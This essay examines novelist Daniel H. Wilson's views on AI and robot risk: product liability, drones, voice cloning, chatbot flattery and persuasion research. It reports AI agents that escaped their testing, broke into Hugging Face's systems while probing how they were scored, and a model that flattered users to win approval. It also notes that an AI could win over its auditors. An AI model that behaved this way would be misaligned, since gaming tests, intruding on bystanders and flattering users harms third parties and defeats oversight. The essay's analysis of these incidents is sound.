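A maker can still certify a machine it can't inspect, up to a point, by counting failures. If a car has a probability *p* of causing a death in any given mile, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the maker needs enough miles without a death to bring that chance below 5%, or about 3/*p* miles. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study are enough to support a claim about injuries, but far too few to support one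 about deaths. After a big enough change to the software, the maker arguably has to start counting again.

Regulators approve drugs on roughly this basis, often without knowing exactly how a drug works, so the black box alone doesn't rule out Wilson's approach. But counting assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is also the problem with the humanoid on the street. It also assumes that the machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

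The second assumption is safe to make about a toaster, but not about AI agents. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, while Hugging Face's own investigation suggested they were trying to get the answers. Either way, the agents were focused on their score, and a maker learns much less when such an agent passes a test. Wilson presented safe tools as the practical alternative to friendly AI, but a company that wants to certify an agent like this has to ask what the agent is aiming at, which is the same question friendly AI was meant to address.

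### A chatbot at the controls

The two kinds of product are also merging, as Wilson expected. He told Newcomer Pod to picture ChatGPT as a homunculus, a tiny person who sits inside a robot and drives it. Engineers give the chatbot a simple programming language for moving the robot's limbs, and someone tells it in English to make a sandwich. The robot's body takes only coordinates as instructions, but the chatbot can work out roughly what making a sandwich involves and translate the request.

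A language model would help Wilson's 2011 robot, which had to treat a balloon as a bowling ball, because the model contains a lot of information about birthday parties and other places where balloons appear. But a robot that can identify what a knife is for may still handle it unsafely.

The arrangement would also make Wilson's question about blame harder to answer. The company that builds the body can't inspect the model, and the model's developer may never have seen the body. If the robot drops a pan of hot oil on somebody, each company can blame the other.

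### Blaming the maker

California is already trying to hold a developer responsible for the actions of agents without bodies. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. No court has yet ruled on these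 claims.

The word "foreseeable" offers a way around the humanoid problem. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that its agents would attack this company in this way. But if the state is right about the 80 incidents, OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agents would get out and do something. On that view, a maker that can't list every danger still has to design for the general kind of danger it can expect. OpenAI has since said that it is isolating its tests better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring.

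Wilson would presumably approve of a court focusing on the manufacturer and ignoring the robot's intentions. But the case fits his consumer-product model badly, because the agents were part of an in-house experiment and Hugging Face was a bystander. California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which don't require anyone to have bought a defective product. Florida pleaded product liability when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, but that suit is about ChatGPT, which people use at home. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the product liability claim the most consequential part of the complaint, and that claim depends on whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product.

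All of these cases came after the harm. Wilson expects that of the United States, where "we don't fix anything until it's broken", he told Newcomer Pod. Toaster makers can work that way because each bad toaster hurts a few people and the next model is better. This approach worked slowly and expensively for social media, and it may work for Hugging Face, which reported that the intruders got into five customer datasets. People who worry about rogue AI fear a failure that nobody can correct afterwards, and product design as Wilson describes it has no method for dealing with such a failure.

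## People as the danger: weapons, persuasion and surveillance

At the end of the 2023 Newcomer Pod interview, Eric Newcomer asked Wilson whether AI would kill us all. Wilson didn't think so. "I think again, it's those psychotic apes," he said, meaning people. For a story about machines and the end of mankind, he recommended Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), in which an automated house goes on making breakfast and running baths after a nuclear war has killed the family. Wilson reads it as a story in which people kill each other while the machines keep "trying to do their thing."

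### The psychotic ape

Wilson had mentioned the killer ape theory earlier in the conversation. He took it to mean that technology advances when people are trying to kill each other, or to stop each other from killing, and he concluded that people will use any technology for that purpose. He and Newcomer contrasted humans, a known killer species, with robots, an imagined one, and Wilson advised watching "the person across the table from you."

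The anatomist Raymond Dart proposed the original theory in 1953. He thought that human ancestors diverged from the other apes by becoming armed hunters, and that their aggression drove human evolution. His evidence included broken animal bones from South African caves, which he took for clubs and daggers. The writer Robert Ardrey made the idea famous in a 1961 book, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* put it on film in the scene Wilson described, where apes touch a monolith and work out how to beat each other to death.

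Anthropologists have mostly dropped Dart's version. Later work on the caves, notably by C. K. Brain, suggested that leopards and hyenas had collected many of the bones and that the supposed hunters were often prey. By one comparison, chimpanzees and bonobos also behave aggressively more than 100 times as often as humans. But researchers haven't returned to the idea of a peaceful prehistory. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, a 2020 paper on a prehistoric killing in Spain, treats that idea as disproved, but says the extent of violence among hunter-gatherers is still in dispute. Dart's emphasis on weapons has held up rather well. According to *Aboriginal Australian weapons and human efficiency* (2024), chimpanzees throw things in aggressive displays but generally not at each other, and hand-held weapons for use on one's own kind appear to be exclusively human.

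The primatologist Richard Wrangham reconciles these findings by arguing that people are unusually restrained in hot-tempered violence but very good at planned violence. This supports Wilson's argument, because planned violence is the kind that needs engineers.

Wilson's argument requires much less than Dart's theory. It requires only that some people are willing to kill with a new technology and that the technology does what they want. There is plenty of historical evidence that some people are willing, although "any technology" goes too far. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so people have so far avoided the ending that Wilson borrowed from Bradbury. Whether the technology will do what people want is a separate question, which evidence about apes cannot answer.

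### Mobile guns and faked calls

Wilson finds military robots dull. He told Lightspeed in 2011 that they are "typically just mobile guns", which he thought was probably the best solution to the problem of killing people. The war in Ukraine largely fits his description. By 2025, Ukrainian and Western officials attributed most of the casualties to drones, and the typical drone was a cheap flying machine with a camera and an explosive, steered by a person. Some also have software that steers the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link. A person still uses the weapon and picks its target, but each improvement of this kind leaves the operator with less to decide.

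In the novel *Robopocalypse*, people get faked phone calls in which a synthetic voice they take for a relative's sends them into danger. Wilson said in 2023 that such calls were becoming possible. He listed them, along with mass disinformation and "hugely distracting events", among the reasons for the US military's interest in how enemies might weaponize such technology.

An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking starts from the premise that anyone can clone a voice from a minute of audio, and asks why phone scams are evolving faster than people's intuitions about trust. Three months after Wilson's interview, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal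 charges.

That call used one famous voice for everybody. Criminals who imitate a grandchild in trouble use a voice the target knows, usually for money and one family at a time. The novel's attack uses familiar voices on a mass scale, which would take a recording of somebody each target trusts and a list of who is related to whom. Nobody seems to have tried it on a whole population. The defense is fairly simple, since hanging up and calling the relative back will usually reveal the fake, but that doesn't help much if thousands of people panic at once.

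### Chatbots that tell people what they want to hear

When asked on Newcomer Pod where the culture was heading, Wilson brought up *Her*, the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his operating system. He thought this was "totally going to happen" because chatbots give us the answers we want, which he called a siren song. His example was the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. Wilson had read the transcripts and thought the engineer was leading the program, rewarding it whenever it produced a version of what he hoped for, almost as if he had asked for a short story about a sentient AI. Wilson expected other people to follow chatbots down "crazy rabbit holes".

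Wilson was right about the flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it agreed with users too readily. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone ill, because many people would be having such episodes without it.

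This case doesn't fit the psychotic ape theory neatly, because nobody at OpenAI wanted to feed delusions. The company trained a model on people's approval, and the model sought approval even when it shouldn't have. That is closer to a model having an unintended aim than to people misusing one.

The best-known example of attachment is Character.AI, a companion service whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of the characters, died by suicide. Other families brought similar cases. The company barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025 and agreed to settle with several families in early 2026. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

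Because the cases were settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death, and lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. Experiments on ordinary users have found milder effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which relationship-seeking chatbots had some effect on users' attachment, while personalized chatbots had no measurable effect on their social and emotional health. Most people could easily be fine while a few are in serious danger, and an average would then hide the people Wilson was worried about.

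The bankruptcy also put users' chats up for sale. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court must still approve. Character.AI says the sale will include user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18.

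### Propaganda for each person

Wilson called propaganda "probably the biggest thing I'm afraid of". Anyone trying to reach millions of people used to have to send them all much the same message, which suited few of them well. A chatbot can write a different message for each person, which he thought made a "mass scale, individualized attack" possible. He saw the best case as advertisers getting better at selling people things they don't need, and the bad case as everybody ending up in an echo chamber.

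Researchers have since tested whether tailoring persuasion to the individual matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had no such conversation.

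The researchers personalized the arguments in three ways. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with personal details such as age, gender and party. In the third version, a second model used those details to choose, from several possible replies, the one it predicted would persuade that person best. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and none of the three methods added more than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, rather than to be as persuasive as it could, added 2.3 points.

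This undercuts the part of the attack that frightened Wilson most, though perhaps by less than one might conclude from the number alone. A chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about someone can still read their objections and answer them. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that gain may come from presenting more facts, but even the "unpersonalized" conversations probably included some of the individual attention Wilson had in mind.

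Other researchers give personalization much more credit. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalization is decisive, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher. But that figure compares GPT-4, given personal details, to human debaters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those details. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, since messages that fit a person's personality or values can be more persuasive than generic ones, but large studies have found that such targeting adds little to a strong generic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization directly, with a far larger sample than Salvi and colleagues used.

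The mass-scale part of Wilson's fear has more support. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, the two sides tied. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it said, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

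Those claims don't have to be true. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. In the 2026 experiments, the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to. On this evidence, a propagandist may do better by giving everyone many plausible claims than by knowing each victim intimately, as Wilson pictured.

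AI can also change people's behavior, not just their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. In a contest with professional fundraisers, AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

But the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on new donations after about four and a half months. A propagandist would therefore have to keep bringing people back. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and most people won't spend that long arguing about housing policy with a machine.

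A chatbot that people already talk to every day overcomes that problem. It might also produce the echo chamber, but these experiments didn't test that. They measured whether an AI could change people's views, and 48% of those who initially opposed its position ended up agreeing with it. In an echo chamber nobody changes their mind, because the chatbot agrees with everyone. Wilson conflated the two, but flattery works against propaganda unless the propagandist wants people to believe what they already do.

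### A pause, lawsuits and Europe

Newcomer asked Wilson about the six-month pause in AI research that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. By the time of the interview, the six months were over and the labs hadn't stopped. Wilson said "why not", as long as the pause lasted only until people had worked out the rules. He called it a nice idea but was "extremely dubious" that it could help, because he couldn't imagine the United States having all its laws ready in six months. He thought the people behind such proposals were really worried about weapons. The letter did include a warning about propaganda, but it also included the question of whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization".

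He was much keener on lawsuits because he believed that all his novels were in ChatGPT's training data, and he had never given permission. When he asked it for a short story in the vein of Daniel H. Wilson, without mentioning a subject, it immediately wrote about robots. This is weaker evidence than he thought, since ChatGPT could have learned from any review of his books that he writes about robots. He said that the companies "have to be sued" so that courts could settle the law in a completely new domain.

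Courts have begun to do so, though not entirely as he wanted. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle one of these cases. But the payment was for downloading pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use. An author's permission may therefore matter less than Wilson hoped.

After the show's hosts laughed at Italy for banning ChatGPT, Wilson said "thank God" that Europeans were interested in privacy. He liked that somebody was refusing to accept the status quo just because a company was worth a fortune. The ban lasted about four weeks that spring, and OpenAI got it lifted by adding privacy notices and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training.

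None of this does much about Wilson's biggest fear. If personal details add less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasiveness, taking them away won't stop a propagandist. Suing OpenAI might help a little more. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model, of a size that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a second model to choose its replies. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service, so a court could still have restrained OpenAI. But a propagandist who got the same result with a second open model wouldn't need the company.

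### From attackers to owners

Two years later, Wilson's worry had shifted to the companies themselves. When Nautilus asked him in October 2025 about his biggest apocalyptic concerns, he described a society that funnels money from the people who have least to the people who have most. He argued that AI depends on data, so companies need everyday people to produce it constantly. He said companies want people to wear cameras, and are putting more cameras in cars and everywhere else "under the guise of safety". He expected humanoid robots in public places to collect data too, and "a few billionaires from five companies" to profit from it all. He suggested walking in the woods without a phone as a form of protest.

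In 2023 Wilson briefly mentioned a "capitalist ape" as a lesser danger than the psychotic one. By 2025 it had become the main danger. The capitalist ape can do harm without wanting to hurt anybody, so this accusation differs from one of misuse. The military android in *Robopocalypse* was a sentry that walked around a town greeting people and memorizing their faces, and in 2011 Wilson presented it as the most sensible use for a humanoid soldier. In 2025 his dystopia included a robot that records everyone it passes.

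He had some evidence on his side. The same month, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. If NEO can't manage a chore, its owner can let a 1X employee operate it remotely and see the home through its cameras. AI also makes old data more useful. Plenty of information about people was always available, but hardly anyone had the patience to dig for it, a condition lawyers call practical obscurity. The Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* connects the loss of this obscurity with AI that makes such digging easy. It also covers the "data broker loophole", through which US agencies can buy information they might otherwise need a warrant to get.

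Wilson's economic claim is less well supported. He told Nautilus that stock markets were doing well while people starved and lost their homes. He blamed society's reorganization around AI but gave no evidence that it was the cause.

Wilson discussed a more hopeful side of this in the August 2026 Carnegie Mellon University podcast. Its show notes list a discussion of how technology that exploits people differs from technology that could make them better. They also describe an idea from *Hole in the Sky*, that colonizers dismissed Indigenous technologies as primitive when these were sophisticated systems built for balance rather than exponential growth. He had given Nautilus the example of forest management, which people overlook because it doesn't look like a gadget.

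This is hard to reconcile with the idea of humans as a psychotic ape. If whole societies developed advanced technology by looking after forests, then killing doesn't drive invention everywhere, and the problem is particular institutions more than the species. That is a better argument than the one he made in 2023, because people can change institutions.

### Why blaming people doesn't clear the machines

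A person can think that humans are dangerous and still fear a rogue AI. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute when interviewers asked Wilson about it in 2011. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued that a superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes and that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it. He wants governments to restrain the people building it.

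The dangers can also make each other worse. If an army lets software make more of a drone's decisions in order to beat a human enemy, losing control of that drone would be more dangerous. Persuasion carries a similar risk, since Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could win over the people who audit it.

Wilson could reply that humans have a record of doing harm and rogue AI doesn't, so sensible people should spend their effort on the danger from humans. This is a reasonable way to rank familiar dangers, but it would have dismissed every new danger until it first did harm. Rogue AI has also had a small record of harm since the Hugging Face break-in, although nobody died in it.

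Wilson has a better reply in his remark that Skynet was realistic only if somebody had programmed it with its goal. Even a rogue AI needs people to build it, connect it to things and keep it running, so restraining people could deal with both misuse and rogue AI. But a law against misuse applies only to people with a bad purpose, and a rogue AI may not involve anyone like that. To cover rogue AI as well, a rule has to limit what companies build and connect even when they mean no harm. The pause that Wilson thought nobody could make work was such a rule.
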